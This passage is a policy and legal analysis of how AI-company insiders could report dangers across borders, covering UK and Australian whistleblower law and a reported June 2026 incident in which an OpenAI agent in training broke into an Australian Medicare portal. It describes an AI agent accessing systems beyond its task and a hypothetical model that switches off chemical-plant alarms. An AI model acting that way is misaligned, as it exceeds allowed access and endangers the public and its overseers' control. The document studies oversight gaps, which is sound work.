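Legally, though, the AI Office and the newspaper are in the same category for Nadia. Under the EU's directive, Jonas could report to the AI Office as easily as to a German authority. Nadia, who does a similar job in London, has to meet several more conditions to send the Office the same facts.

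In an exceptionally serious case, she needn't have told anyone else first. According to the guidance, the law doesn't define "exceptionally serious", so a tribunal decides each case on its facts. A real prospect of mass deaths would surely qualify, and a one in ten chance of a chemical accident might. A worker learns whether her case qualified only after she has sent the report and lost her job.

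### No AI body on the list

The official list in *The Public Interest Disclosure (Prescribed Persons) Order 2014* has dozens of entries, but in April 2026 it included no body with a remit for AI. The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models with companies' voluntary cooperation, wasn't on it.

The government amended the Order on 2 June 2026. According to the update history of its online list, this added some bodies and changed the remits of others. Nothing suggests that the institute was one of them. In November, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, still named insufficient protection for whistleblowers as one of ten gaps in British AI safety.

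Nadia therefore has to find a body whose remit happens to cover her report. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's main workplace safety regulator, takes reports about dangers to the public from people's work, but only for the industries it supervises. Local councils supervise most offices, so if a dangerous AI model were built or tested in an office near King's Cross, the prescribed person could be the London Borough of Camden, whose inspectors spend much of their time on restaurants and shops.

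One other option she might overlook is the Business Secretary, to whom the Order lets workers report "consumer safety" concerns. When the government updated its online list, also called *Whistleblowing*, in November 2025, the Business Secretary's entry mentioned only company misconduct and trade sanctions. An engineer worried about a chatbot that gives the public dangerous medical advice could miss a suitable recipient by relying on that list. This option wouldn't suit Nadia as well, since chemical manufacturers aren't consumers.

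She could also write to a Member of Parliament. MPs can receive reports on any matter on the list, so she wouldn't have to decide whether hers concerned health and safety or consumer protection. An MP can't order a company to do anything, but can question ministers and pass the report to a committee. *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic giving evidence to that committee in October 2026 about why they had left.

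If Nadia reports to the wrong body, she may still be protected, because she needs only a reasonable belief that the matter is within its remit. But she would struggle to argue that her belief was reasonable if the body's entry on the list has nothing to do with her report. She couldn't make that argument at all for the AI Security Institute unless ministers add it to the list.

### How a body gets onto the list

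The Security Industry Authority (SIA) licenses security guards and regulates the private security industry, but until June 2026 a guard who reported illegal activity to it had to meet the conditions for reporting to "anyone else". The SIA had asked the government to close this gap, as its chief executive explained in *SIA begins process of gaining PIDA prescribed person status* (2026).

The UK Parliament's *Public Interest Disclosure (Prescribed Persons) (Amendment) Order 2026* (2026) records what followed:

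1. The government made the order on 28 April.
2. It laid the order before both Houses on 1 May.
3. The order took effect on 2 June.
4. Either House could still object until 1 July.

Ministers needed no new Act and no vote. Under this procedure, an order stands unless one of the Houses rejects it.

To prepare for the change, the SIA consulted the whistleblowing charity Protect, wrote guidance and redesigned its online form so that reports would be more useful to its investigators (Security Industry Authority, *Greater protection for whistleblowing to the SIA now in place*, 2026). The SIA's status covers only its existing work for now. The government plans to extend it to the SIA's duties under Martyn's Law, which concerns terrorist attacks on public venues, once that law takes effect in 2027.

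Ministers could add the AI Security Institute in the same way. The main objection is that the institute isn't a regulator, as prescribed persons usually are. But the Order already includes MPs, so a prescribed person doesn't need the power to punish anyone. A more serious worry is that AI companies, which let the institute test their models voluntarily, might become less willing to do so if it also collected complaints from their staff. The institute could reduce this risk by having a separate team handle the complaints.

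Another benefit of listing would be that most prescribed persons must publish a yearly report on how many disclosures they received, how many they decided to act on and what they did.

Ministers could also list a foreign authority. They seem to have done so before, because the guidance still exempts the European Securities and Markets Authority, an EU body in Paris, from the yearly report, though it no longer appears in the Order. The government probably removed it in 2022, when an amendment added seven bodies and deleted one (Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy, *Explanatory Memorandum to the Public Interest Disclosure (Prescribed Persons) (Amendment) Order 2022*, 2022). If ministers listed the AI Office for breaches of the EU AI Act, Nadia could report to it on nearly the same terms as Jonas.

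### Gagging clauses and the tribunal

Nadia's contract almost certainly forbids her to share test results. British law makes such clauses, and non-disclosure agreements in settlements, void to the extent that they would prevent a protected disclosure. The clause in her contract otherwise remains valid, so the company can still sue her for breach of contract if she sends the results to someone without meeting the conditions for a protected disclosure.

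The parent company might also have its own agreement with her, such as a share agreement, and might try to enforce it in an American court. A judge there would have to decide whether the British rule applied, so she couldn't rely on it.

If she loses her job, she can claim unfair dismissal however recently she started, with no upper limit on compensation for her losses. This matters in an industry with very high salaries, and her claim could include the value of shares she lost. A worker who keeps her job but is mistreated in other ways, such as by being demoted or given a bad reference, can claim for financial loss and injury to feelings under section 47B of the Act. Colleagues who punish her can also be personally liable.

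The deadlines are short. In April 2026, Lewis Silkin gave the normal limit as three months. The 2025 Act provides for six months, so she should check which limit applies when she loses her job. She has seven days to ask for "interim relief", an order that keeps her salary coming until the tribunal decides the case. Lewis Silkin says workers rarely use it. It could be the most valuable remedy for a foreign engineer whose visa depends on her job, although she would need advice on whether the order preserved her right to stay.

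American companies often split decisions between offices, which could make it harder to prove why she was dismissed. A manager in California might decide to get rid of her and give her poor performance reviews, and a human resources officer in London might then dismiss her in good faith. In a similar case, *Royal Mail v Jhuti* (2019), a manager invented performance problems after an employee's disclosure. The Supreme Court ruled that the manager's hidden reason was the real reason for the dismissal, even though the person who made the final decision knew nothing about it.

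### Colleagues in other countries

The Employment Rights Act doesn't specify where a person has to work to claim unfair dismissal. The House of Lords mostly settled the question in *Lawson v Serco* (2006), which combined three cases. It held that a security guard at a British base on Ascension Island, a youth worker at British bases in Germany, and a Hong Kong airline's pilot based at Heathrow could all claim.

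The Lords held that the Act normally covers people who work in Great Britain. It also covers those who travel for work but are based there, and a few expatriates, such as staff a British business sends abroad to work for its operations at home.

Later judges turned this into a more general test. In *Ravat v Halliburton* (2012), the Supreme Court allowed a claim by a man who lived in Preston and worked in Libya four weeks out of every eight. It asked whether his job had a strong enough connection with Great Britain and British employment law.

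Whistleblowers have to pass this test too. In *Clyde & Co v Bates van Winkelhof*, a lawyer with a London firm who worked mostly in Tanzania said that the head of the firm's local partner had admitted paying bribes. The Court of Appeal accepted in 2012 that her connection with Britain was strong enough, and the Supreme Court held in 2014 that she was a worker. But a banker employed in Singapore by Standard Chartered, a British bank, lost at the appeal tribunal in *Smania v Standard Chartered Bank* (2014), where he argued that whistleblower claims should reach further than other claims because they serve the public.

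His argument resembles Liu's and Garvey's in the United States, and it failed for a similar reason. Section 43B(2) widens the range of wrongdoing that counts but not the group of people who can sue.

If Nadia's company sent her to San Francisco for six months, she would probably keep her British rights. A colleague who has always worked in San Francisco has none, even if she reports a danger in London. An engineer who lives in Zurich and works remotely for the London team would have an arguable case, and the outcome might depend on how often she travelled to Britain and who managed her.

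### What the AI Security Institute could do

The institute has the technical staff best suited to assess Nadia's report. If the company has given it access to the model, it could repeat her simulations and see whether the model switches off alarms again. It could then raise the problem with the company, which might listen because it values the institute's opinion.

The institute's influence ends there, because it describes itself as a research organisation within government. *Guardrails for growth* points out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access to new models before release, or action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that the institute can't force a company to disclose information, change a model or delay a release, and that nobody has to tell Parliament or the public if a company refuses pre-release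 testing by the institute.

The paper calls one of these weaknesses the institute's clearest failure. That seems unfair, since only Parliament can give the institute powers. Its informal position also has some advantages. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, writes that the institute keeps Britain in touch with the United States and China as they develop more powerful agents, but is treading "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. A body that could fine American companies might see fewer of their unreleased models.

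The institute could still use Nadia's report to warn the AI Office or German authorities, which have power over the customers. She would have to agree if the details could identify her. It would be quicker for her to write to the AI Office herself, once she had met the conditions for doing so.

### What the regulators could do

HSE inspectors can enter workplaces in Great Britain, demand documents and stop work that creates a risk of serious injury. If one of the German manufacturers used the same model at a plant on Teesside, HSE could order that plant to stop relying on it. This would be faster than any action the AI Office could take on the model itself, and inspectors would need to know only that the model sometimes turns off alarms, not how it works.

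HSE can't do this in Germany, where local inspectors have similar powers. It also has no obvious way to make the American developer fix the model. Camden's inspectors have much the same powers over the offices they supervise, but they would be unlikely to find anything dangerous at Nadia's desk.

The Information Commissioner enforces data protection law and can fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commissioner would be a good recipient if the model had leaked personal data, but Nadia's simulations contain none.

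The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) deals with competition and the unfair treatment of consumers. Since 2025 it has been able to fine companies up to 10% of worldwide turnover for breaches of consumer law, without going to court first. It might act if the company also sold the model to British consumers and lied to them about its safety, but sales to German manufacturers are outside its remit.

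Ofcom can take reports about services under the Online Safety Act, which Parliament wrote mainly for social media, search engines and pornography sites. Nadia's employer has a British subsidiary, so Ofcom would have more leverage over the company than it had over 4chan, but software in a chemical plant isn't the kind of online service Ofcom regulates.

None of these four regulators is well suited to act on a dangerous model in Germany, because each one's powers depend on a product, a workplace or a group of people in Britain.

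### Clearview and the reach of British law

The Clearview case shows that British law can apply to companies abroad when Parliament has written it to do so. Clearview AI, an American company, copied billions of photographs of faces from the internet and let police forces search them. In May 2022 the Information Commissioner fined it about £7.5 million and ordered it to delete the data of people in the UK.

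Clearview appealed. It had no office in Britain and by then no British customers, but UK data protection law also covers foreign companies whose processing relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in the UK. In October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal agreed that Clearview's service related to such monitoring. It still cancelled the fine, because Clearview's customers were foreign police and security agencies and the tribunal thought the law didn't cover work done for them.

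The Upper Tribunal reversed that ruling in October 2025. It held that a private company isn't exempt from the law merely because its customers are foreign governments, and that the Commissioner therefore had authority over Clearview. It sent the case back to the First-tier Tribunal to decide the rest of Clearview's appeal. No final decision on the fine seems to be public.

The result helps insiders at foreign companies that handle British people's data, because someone like a former Clearview engineer could report to the Commissioner with some confidence that the law applies. But establishing this took more than three years, and Clearview may never pay, since it has no obvious assets in Britain.

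The case helps Nadia much less. The Commissioner won because data protection law expressly covers foreign companies that monitor people in the UK. Britain has no equivalent law for foreign companies whose AI models endanger people in the UK.

### The case for a new law

In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for a new AI law. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), describes the existing law as "patchy and confused". Many regulators deal with some harms from AI, but none coordinates the work. The committee also thinks developers can too easily pass liability to the companies that use their models, although those companies are often less able to prevent harm.

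That is close to Nadia's situation. A plant operator has duties to keep its workers safe but can't see the simulations in which the model disables alarms. The developer can see them but, at least in Britain, has no specific legal duty to act on them.

The committee made 20 recommendations, including duties for developers to check for and deal with risks (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*). Its chair, Alex Sobel, wants a single AI regulator "with the teeth to ensure enforcement" (*Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026). The committee's report is mainly about discrimination, privacy and people's ability to get redress, so a law that followed it closely might be less useful for handling a warning about a chemical plant.

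*Guardrails for growth*, published two months later, addresses the problem more directly. The gaps it lists include the lack of legal powers to access models, require incident reports and halt a deployment, and the lack of control over models that companies use internally, the subject of Owen's report. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, had already raised incident reporting in a letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She asked the AI minister what reporting requirements applied to accidents like the Hugging Face break-in and whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

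ControlAI, which lobbies for strict limits on advanced AI, has proposed giving the missing powers to the AI Security Institute by turning it into an independent regulator. The government was once drafting a more modest bill, which would have made companies' voluntary safety commitments binding and the institute more independent, according to press reports cited in the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*. No such bill has become law.

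### The case for the existing regulators

The British government has long preferred to let each regulator handle AI in its own field. The Tony Blair Institute sees merit in this approach because it is adaptable and takes account of how people use the technology. HSE understands chemical plants far better than a new AI regulator would, and an order to the plant can prevent an accident regardless of why the model misbehaved.

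Companies based in the United States and China develop most of the strongest models, and *Guardrails for growth* places those companies outside Britain's reach. If a British regulator demanded access to an American company's unreleased model, the company might refuse and could delay its products in Britain. The EU's AI Office has the same problem, although the EU market is several times larger.

But many regulators lack the money, powers and technical staff for the job, as the Tony Blair Institute also points out. Some dangers also fall outside every regulator's remit. HSE can deal with a model that disables alarms in a British factory, but it is unclear which regulator should receive a report about a model that helps people make biological weapons or gets out of its test environment. Existing regulators seem the better choice for harms in a particular industry, but a poor one for risks that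 come from the model itself.

The government has not yet committed to a bill. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He wants countries to agree on a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027.

Whistleblower law has changed little in the meantime. The government commissioned a review of the framework and published it in 2025, but that year's Employment Rights Act added only sexual harassment to the kinds of wrongdoing that workers can report. Ministers could still make Nadia's choice easier without a bill or an international agreement. They could add the AI Security Institute to the list of prescribed persons through the same kind of order that took five weeks to cover security guards.

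## The OpenAI agent that breached an Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was training in-house broke into an Australian government website. Australia had no AI regulator, and OpenAI doesn't train its models there. The government learned of the break-in almost three months later, when OpenAI told it.

### From the breach to the prime minister's speech

In November the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach in parliament. Most of these dates come from the summary in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026):

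| Date (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach internally |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox for tips from the public |
| 11 September | Staff read the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability |
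| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber-security officials have heard |
| 24 September | The prime minister reveals the breach at the United Nations in New York |

The agent's task was to research medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. Services Australia, the agency that administers the public health insurance scheme, runs that portal.

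OpenAI said the agent had reached aggregate health statistics and file names, as Mitchell (2026) reports in *Experts urge tighter AI controls after Medicare breach*. The company's email also mentioned parts of internal program files and settings. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information. It later named four agencies whose sites its models had accessed that month, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*.

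OpenAI said the agent ran on an internal model without the safeguards of its public products, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). The company found the breach in a retrospective review of what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell Australia (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, 2026). In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company apologised for the break-ins and for its response. In November Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable" but its direct effects "minor" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026).

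### Who could have taken a warning in July

Suppose Daniel, a hypothetical engineer in San Francisco, had come across the break-in in OpenAI's logs on 6 July and wanted to warn Australia.

Services Australia could have done the most with his report. With the date and the name of the portal, its staff could have searched their records and fixed the fault. They needed five days to confirm the vulnerability after OpenAI's email, and might have needed longer after a message from a stranger. The agency had no power over OpenAI. Other health authorities were in much the same position, although the Institute of Health and Welfare could have checked whether the agent's attempt on its data had failed.

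The Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency that also leads on cyber security, takes incident reports from anyone. It could have helped Services Australia and warned other departments, which would have been useful because OpenAI's models had accessed several agencies' sites. It could also have asked its American counterparts to contact the company. But it isn't a regulator, so it couldn't have ordered OpenAI to hand over logs or stop a training run.

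The federal police could have opened an investigation, but they would have needed American help to get evidence from San Francisco. It is still unclear whether the breach broke any Australian law, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). Australia's computer offences generally require intent, and OpenAI says the incident was unintentional.

The Australian AI Safety Institute, part of the industry department, could have helped other agencies understand the report, but it had no power to make a company do anything.

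The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) regulates companies and financial markets, so it would have been an odd place to send a warning about a medical statistics portal. It could have passed the facts to the cyber-security agencies, but OpenAI isn't listed in Australia, and training an unsafe model isn't an offence under company law. ASIC still matters because it is the only one of these authorities Daniel could report to with a claim to protection from retaliation.

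### The whistleblower part of the Corporations Act

Part 9.4AAA of the Corporations Act 2001 protects a company's current and former officers and employees, its suppliers, the suppliers' staff, and the relatives of these people. Outside testers therefore qualify. People who report anonymously are also protected.

The report must concern a "regulated entity", which includes Australian companies and, through a reference to the Constitution, foreign corporations. A foreign corporation doesn't need a stock listing or an office in Australia to meet the definition, so OpenAI's American parent company seems to fall within it.

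Daniel would need reasonable grounds to suspect one of several things. The broadest is "misconduct, or an improper state of affairs". Another is a federal offence punishable by 12 months or more in prison. Unauthorised access to restricted data carries up to two years, so he might qualify on that ground even if prosecutors later decided that OpenAI had committed no crime.

The Act also covers conduct that "represents a danger to the public or the financial system". Under ASIC's guidance for companies, a significant risk to public safety is reportable even if nobody has broken a law. The Act sets no minimum number of victims and doesn't use "likely", a word that causes serious problems for forecasts in Britain.

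The theft of some aggregate statistics probably endangers nobody. Daniel would do better to report that the company trained a model capable of breaking into government computers, and did so without the safeguards it uses for its products. That sounds much more like a danger to the public, although a court would still have to decide how serious the danger must be.

The limits on who can receive a report are a bigger problem. Reports to senior managers or a lawyer can be protected, but the only authorities that qualify are ASIC, the banking supervisor APRA, and any other federal bodies that regulations add. Services Australia, the Signals Directorate and the Privacy Commissioner don't seem to be among them. Daniel would be protected if he told ASIC, which could do little, but not if he told the agency that could fix the portal.

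After reporting to ASIC, he could go to a journalist or an Australian member of parliament in two situations. The first is a substantial and imminent danger to someone's health or safety or to the environment, which stolen statistics are unlikely to create. The second requires him to wait 90 days, have no reason to think anyone is acting on the report, and believe that going public is in the public interest. Ninety days from 6 July is 4 October, and by then Albanese had told the United Nations about the breach.

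### Whether it protects someone in San Francisco

The Australian Act gives Daniel a stronger legal basis than Liu and Garvey had in the American courts. It names foreign corporations, and a general section extends its provisions to conduct outside Australia and to people who don't live there, as far as the wording of each provision allows.

A judge might still hesitate because the Act, read literally, would let an Australian court hear a claim from any worker punished by a foreign corporation for reporting a danger, even if neither had ever dealt with Australia. A court would probably look for a real connection to the country. Daniel's connection is fairly good, because the break-in happened there, he reported it to an Australian authority, and his employer has Australian customers. No Australian court seems to have decided a case like his.

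If he won, the court could award compensation, which he could try to collect from OpenAI's Australian income. The court could hardly make the company rehire him in San Francisco. The Act also bars companies from enforcing a contract against someone because of a protected report, but a Californian judge hearing a claim under his confidentiality agreement might not apply that rule. He would probably rely more on California's general whistleblower statute, if he could show that the same conduct broke American law.

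A colleague in Australia would be much safer. OpenAI announced plans for a Sydney office in 2025, and the Act would clearly cover an employee there who reported the breach to ASIC. Courts do enforce the Act within Australia. In 2025 the Federal Court ordered TerraCom, an Australian coal miner, to pay A$7.5 million in ASIC's first case over a company's treatment of a whistleblower.

### What the Privacy Act adds

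The Privacy Act 1988 covers foreign companies with an "Australian link", which includes carrying on business in Australia. Until December 2022, the company also had to collect or hold the personal information there, but Parliament removed that condition. OpenAI sells subscriptions to Australians, so the link should be easy to prove.

An Australian tribunal went further in 2023 in a case against Clearview AI, the face-search company that British authorities also pursued. It held that Clearview carried on business in Australia because it kept collecting pictures from servers there even after it stopped offering its service to Australian police. The Privacy Commissioner later decided not to spend more resources on the company, so the ruling had little practical effect.

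The Medicare breach falls outside the Act for a simpler reason, because the Act protects only personal information. A table showing how many people in a state claimed for a certain treatment isn't personal information, unless a figure is small enough to identify a patient. If Daniel had seen patient records in the logs, the Commissioner could have investigated OpenAI, demanded documents and gone to court for a penalty of A$50 million or more. Without them, the Commissioner could mainly have asked whether Services Australia protects its data properly.

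### Whether OpenAI had to tell anyone

OpenAI seems to have had no legal duty to tell Australia about the breach. Four sets of rules come close:

- *Data breaches.* The Privacy Act requires an organisation to notify the Commissioner and the people affected when a breach of personal information it holds is likely to cause serious harm. That duty would have been Services Australia's, because it held the data, even though only OpenAI knew about the break-in.
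- *Critical infrastructure.* Operators of essential services such as hospitals and power stations must report serious cyber incidents within 12 hours. OpenAI didn't operate the portal.
- *Ransomware.* Businesses must report ransom payments under the Cyber Security Act 2024, which the Department of Home Affairs' *Appendix B Status of Horizon 1 initiatives* describes as a "no fault, no liability" duty. Nobody paid a ransom.
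- *California's SB 53.* None of its four kinds of critical safety incident seems to fit a break-in that hurt nobody.

The government knew about a related gap. In December 2025, iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* reported that the agency might get powers to make outside organisations disclose breaches quickly. The plan covered organisations that lose government identifiers such as Medicare numbers, so it wouldn't have helped here.

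### What an insider's report would have changed

A report on 6 July would have reached Australia 66 days before OpenAI's email. For about twelve weeks, mostly after Daniel's discovery, anyone who found the fault in the portal could have exploited it. This is the strongest reason to think his report would have helped, and it holds even if no authority has power over OpenAI.

OpenAI sent the email 29 days after it recorded the breach. Until then, only an insider could have told the Australian government that the company knew. An insider could also have said whether managers were still running the model with internet access. Once the email arrived, Services Australia had the basic facts, and an insider's report would have been useful mainly for checking the company's account.

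Daniel's warning might have gone unnoticed too, since he would probably have used the same public inbox. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) cites a Guardian report that OpenAI used AI to help write its email, which suggests the company took little care over it. Daniel could have improved his chances of being noticed by also writing to the Signals Directorate.

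### The changes Australia has announced

In April 2026 the Australian Government's *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* (2026) still described established laws as "the foundation" for dealing with AI risks. On 10 November Albanese announced an AI safety regulator and six duties for AI companies. The duties would include notifying the government of incidents rapidly, allowing independent testing of models, and keeping security controls at every stage of development. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027 and hasn't yet set the penalties.

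The duties would apply to every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia. If the bill keeps that design, the regulator could ask about a model the company uses only in-house, without first having to show that the model is on the market. The AI Office does not clearly have this authority over unreleased models.

The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review by its own agencies, though it hasn't published the findings. Bot Mutiny quotes several of the recommendations. One is that the government consider requiring AI safety incidents to be reported within a set time. Another is a possible offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model, which would apply if the developer hadn't taken reasonable steps to stop it. Prosecutors wouldn't have to prove that anyone intended a break-in, so a case could depend on what staff knew and what managers did about it. An insider's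 evidence would be very valuable in such a case.

Recommendation 4 comes closest to Daniel's problem. It asks for options to encourage timely reports, such as protections for disclosures by "AI developers and others", modelled on Australia's "Limited Use" rules. Those rules restrict how the government can use what an organisation tells government cyber-security officials about an incident, so that organisations aren't afraid to report. They don't protect an employee from losing his job. "Others" could include employees, but the government would need to write a different kind of protection for them. Adding the new regulator to the Corporations Act's list of recipients would be a good start.

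A parliamentary committee has proposed placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). Reporting would be these experts' job, whereas Daniel would risk losing his job by reporting. But Australia can't place experts in a San Francisco office without the company's agreement, so it would have to make access a condition of doing business in Australia. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the committee that the company would support mandatory incident reporting.

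### Objections to the plans

Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, thinks fines won't work because the companies are so rich that "it's almost impossible to fine them enough". He wants the people who run them to be criminally liable. That would frighten executives more than a fine, but Australia would have to extradite an American executive who stayed at home before it could try them, whereas it could collect a fine from the company's Australian income.

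The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people able to test the models and investigate incidents. This is a serious objection, because few people enforce the EU's rules, which cover a much larger market.

Anna-Maria Arabia, chief executive of the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, argues that the regulator will be effective only if Australia joins the supply chain for frontier AI. So (2026) reports in *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* that she wants Australia to attract the computing used to train models, and sees copyright rules as the main barrier. Training models in Australia would give officials servers to inspect. But the regulator could be effective without local training, because a company that wants Australian customers has a reason to obey wherever it trains.

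It is also uncertain whether the new rules would have covered the June breach. Reporters asked Albanese, and he didn't answer directly.

### Other countries without an AI regulator

Much of this case applies elsewhere, because an agency in almost any country can fix its own website after a tip, whatever its law on AI. Protection and enforcement are harder to generalise. Australia's whistleblower law is unusual in naming foreign corporations and covering dangers to the public, so an insider who reported to a country with a narrower law would have even less legal protection. Australia is also a rich American ally whose prime minister could complain to OpenAI's chief executive in person, and OpenAI wanted to keep doing business there. A poorer country with few paying customers might get the same email, but it would be less likely to get an apology, a local taskforce and a company executive at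 its parliamentary inquiry.

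## Proposals for carrying reports across borders

Daniel, Maya and Nadia each had to choose between the authority best able to act on their report and the one they could report to with legal protection. Several proposals would make that choice easier, though most address only one part of it.

### Protecting reports to foreign authorities

Each country could protect workers who report to other countries' regulators. If California's whistleblower laws covered reports to the AI Office, Maya could send her evidence to Brussels and sue at home if her employer fired her for it. This would change only her protection, because the AI Office can already receive her report and would have the same powers over the company.

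AIWI's model provisions, in the July 2026 guide by Ganz and Koch, leave out foreign authorities but are otherwise generous. They would protect people who raise concerns as part of their normal duties, such as safety testers, because a company could otherwise argue that a tester was only doing her job. Any dismissal within 90 days of a report would count as retaliation unless the employer proved otherwise. Agencies that take reports would need access to technical experts and would have to reply by set deadlines.

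Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, turn many of these ideas into amendments to the bill pending in Congress. They write for AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, a think tank. Two of their amendments would help people whose work crosses borders:

- *Visas.* If an employer withdrew a worker's visa petition because of a report, that would count as retaliation. A worker with credible evidence of this could stay and work in the United States for up to two years, and longer if her complaint was still pending.
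- *Outside testers.* The bill covers a developer's employees and contractors, but many testers work for separate organisations that have a partnership with the developer. The amendment would cover anyone with access to an unreleased system under a written agreement. A tester in London would fit that definition, although a judge would still have to decide whether the Act applied abroad.

They also want the bill to cover breaches of state AI laws. Otherwise, a researcher who reported a breach of California's safety rules would have no federal protection. The same reasoning applies to the EU AI Act, which binds many of the same companies, but the proposal doesn't include it.

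The amendments would protect some people who go public, for example when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is serious and imminent. The guide, which shares two authors with the amendments, advises against such protection because it has no precedent in the United States. The amendments' approach is better for cross-border cases because going public is the only route in either document by which a protected report would reach a foreign regulator, even if only through the press.

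Companies would object that they can't trust foreign regulators with their trade secrets. If an American agency leaks a company's documents, the company can complain to Congress or sue, but it would have little recourse against a foreign ministry that did the same. This is a strong objection to a broad clause, because a law that protected reports to any government would protect an engineer who described a lab's security to a state that wanted to steal its models. A narrower clause could name particular authorities, as Britain's list of prescribed persons does, and cover only the information they need to judge a product sold in their market.

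Nobody in Congress seems to have proposed even the narrow version. The GRANITE Act would move in the opposite direction by letting Americans sue some foreign regulators. AIWI may be right to leave the idea out for now, since Congress hasn't yet passed a bill that protects reports to U.S. agencies.

### Psst and its digital safe

Someone without legal protection could instead leave the evidence with a private intermediary. The best known for technology workers is Psst, a non-profit that the lawyer Jennifer Gibson co-founded in September 2024. According to TIME, Psst opened its "safe", an online deposit box for technology and government insiders, on the day of Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025.

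A depositor writes a detailed description of her concern, and Psst stores it in encrypted form. Psst tells people to use a personal device with no work software, and to leave the site and clear their browser's cache if they have opened it on another device. *Identity Verification and Collective Safety with Psst*, from Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab, describes the system the lab built for the safe. The system is meant to confirm that a person works for a company while revealing as little else about her as possible.

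She can then either talk to a free lawyer straight away, anonymously if she prefers, or ask Psst to do nothing unless a colleague reports something similar. If that happens and both people agree, Psst puts them in touch. They can get confidential legal advice and perhaps sue. Columbia Journalism Review reports that Psst may also take the story to a journalist who specialises in the subject.

The second option is meant to help people who are afraid to be the first to speak. How well it works depends on how many people know about the problem. Suppose each of them independently has a 5% chance of making a deposit. If 50 people know, the chance that at least two do so is about 72%. If only five people know, it is about 2%. The safe therefore seems well suited to something like a company-wide habit of misleading customers, but not to a test result that only one small team has seen.

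Psst lists coverage in the *Washington Post*, *Wired* and *Semafor*, but its record is hard to judge because it doesn't seem to have published how many deposits or matches it has had, or whether any regulator has acted on a case. It could publish those numbers without exposing anyone.

Developments Today's *Whistleblowing Goes Global*, a rewrite of a *Rest of World* article, presents the safe as independent of any national legal framework. The software is, but its user is still subject to her own country's law. Lin might commit China's trade-secret offence by making the deposit, even if nobody ever opened it. An American lawyer could keep her confidence but couldn't defend her in a Hangzhou court. Waiting for a match would also be useless, because her lab plans to publish the model in two weeks.

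AIWI's Third Opinion service might be safer for Lin. It lets insiders put anonymous questions to independent experts without revealing confidential information. She could ask whether a certain kind of test result would normally delay a release. The answer might help her decide whether to go to a Chinese regulator, but nobody would learn about the model from it.

Psst answers none of the three questions by itself. It can't order a developer to do anything, and a deposit doesn't give anyone a legal claim against an employer. But its lawyers can find out which authority would take a report and which law would protect the sender, and that could save someone like Nadia from a serious mistake.

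### Regulators that pass evidence to each other

Under another approach, the insider would report at home, where the law protects her, and regulators would send the evidence abroad. Nadia could tell the Health and Safety Executive about the model that switches off alarms, and its officials would pass her results to inspectors in Germany. This would help with all three questions, but only if her own country had a suitable authority and a law that protected her adequately.

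Securities regulators have done this since 2002 under an agreement run by the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO). IOSCO's *Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding* (2002) is not legally binding, but its terms are fairly demanding:

- A regulator that receives a request must hand over what it has in its files. It must also obtain bank records, trading records and statements from people on the other regulator's behalf.
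- It can't refuse because the conduct would be legal in its own country.
- It may refuse if helping would break its domestic law, or on grounds of "public interest or essential national interest".
- The regulator that gets the information must keep it confidential, but may use it in enforcement cases, including public ones.
- Each regulator should make reasonable efforts to send others useful information without waiting for them to ask.

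The last of these would matter most for insider reports, because the German inspectors couldn't ask for Nadia's results without knowing they existed.

Before a regulator can sign, a team of its peers checks that its country's laws let it do all this. The agreement had eight signatories in its first year. IOSCO gives the number as 131 in its work programme for 2026, and Mondo Visione reports that Belize was the latest to join as of the annual meeting in May. Regulators have a strong reason to sign, since IOSCO won't otherwise admit them as full members (IOSCO 2022).

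Use has grown even faster than membership. Regulators exchanged information 56 times in 2003, 5,532 times in 2021 and 6,359 times in 2024, which brought the total to about 63,000, according to IOSCO's *Annual Report 2024*. These numbers show that regulators find the system worth using, but not how often a regulator refused a request or sent information too late to help. In October 2024, IOSCO introduced a new procedure for members that don't comply, which suggests that some members haven't complied.

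### How China has taken part

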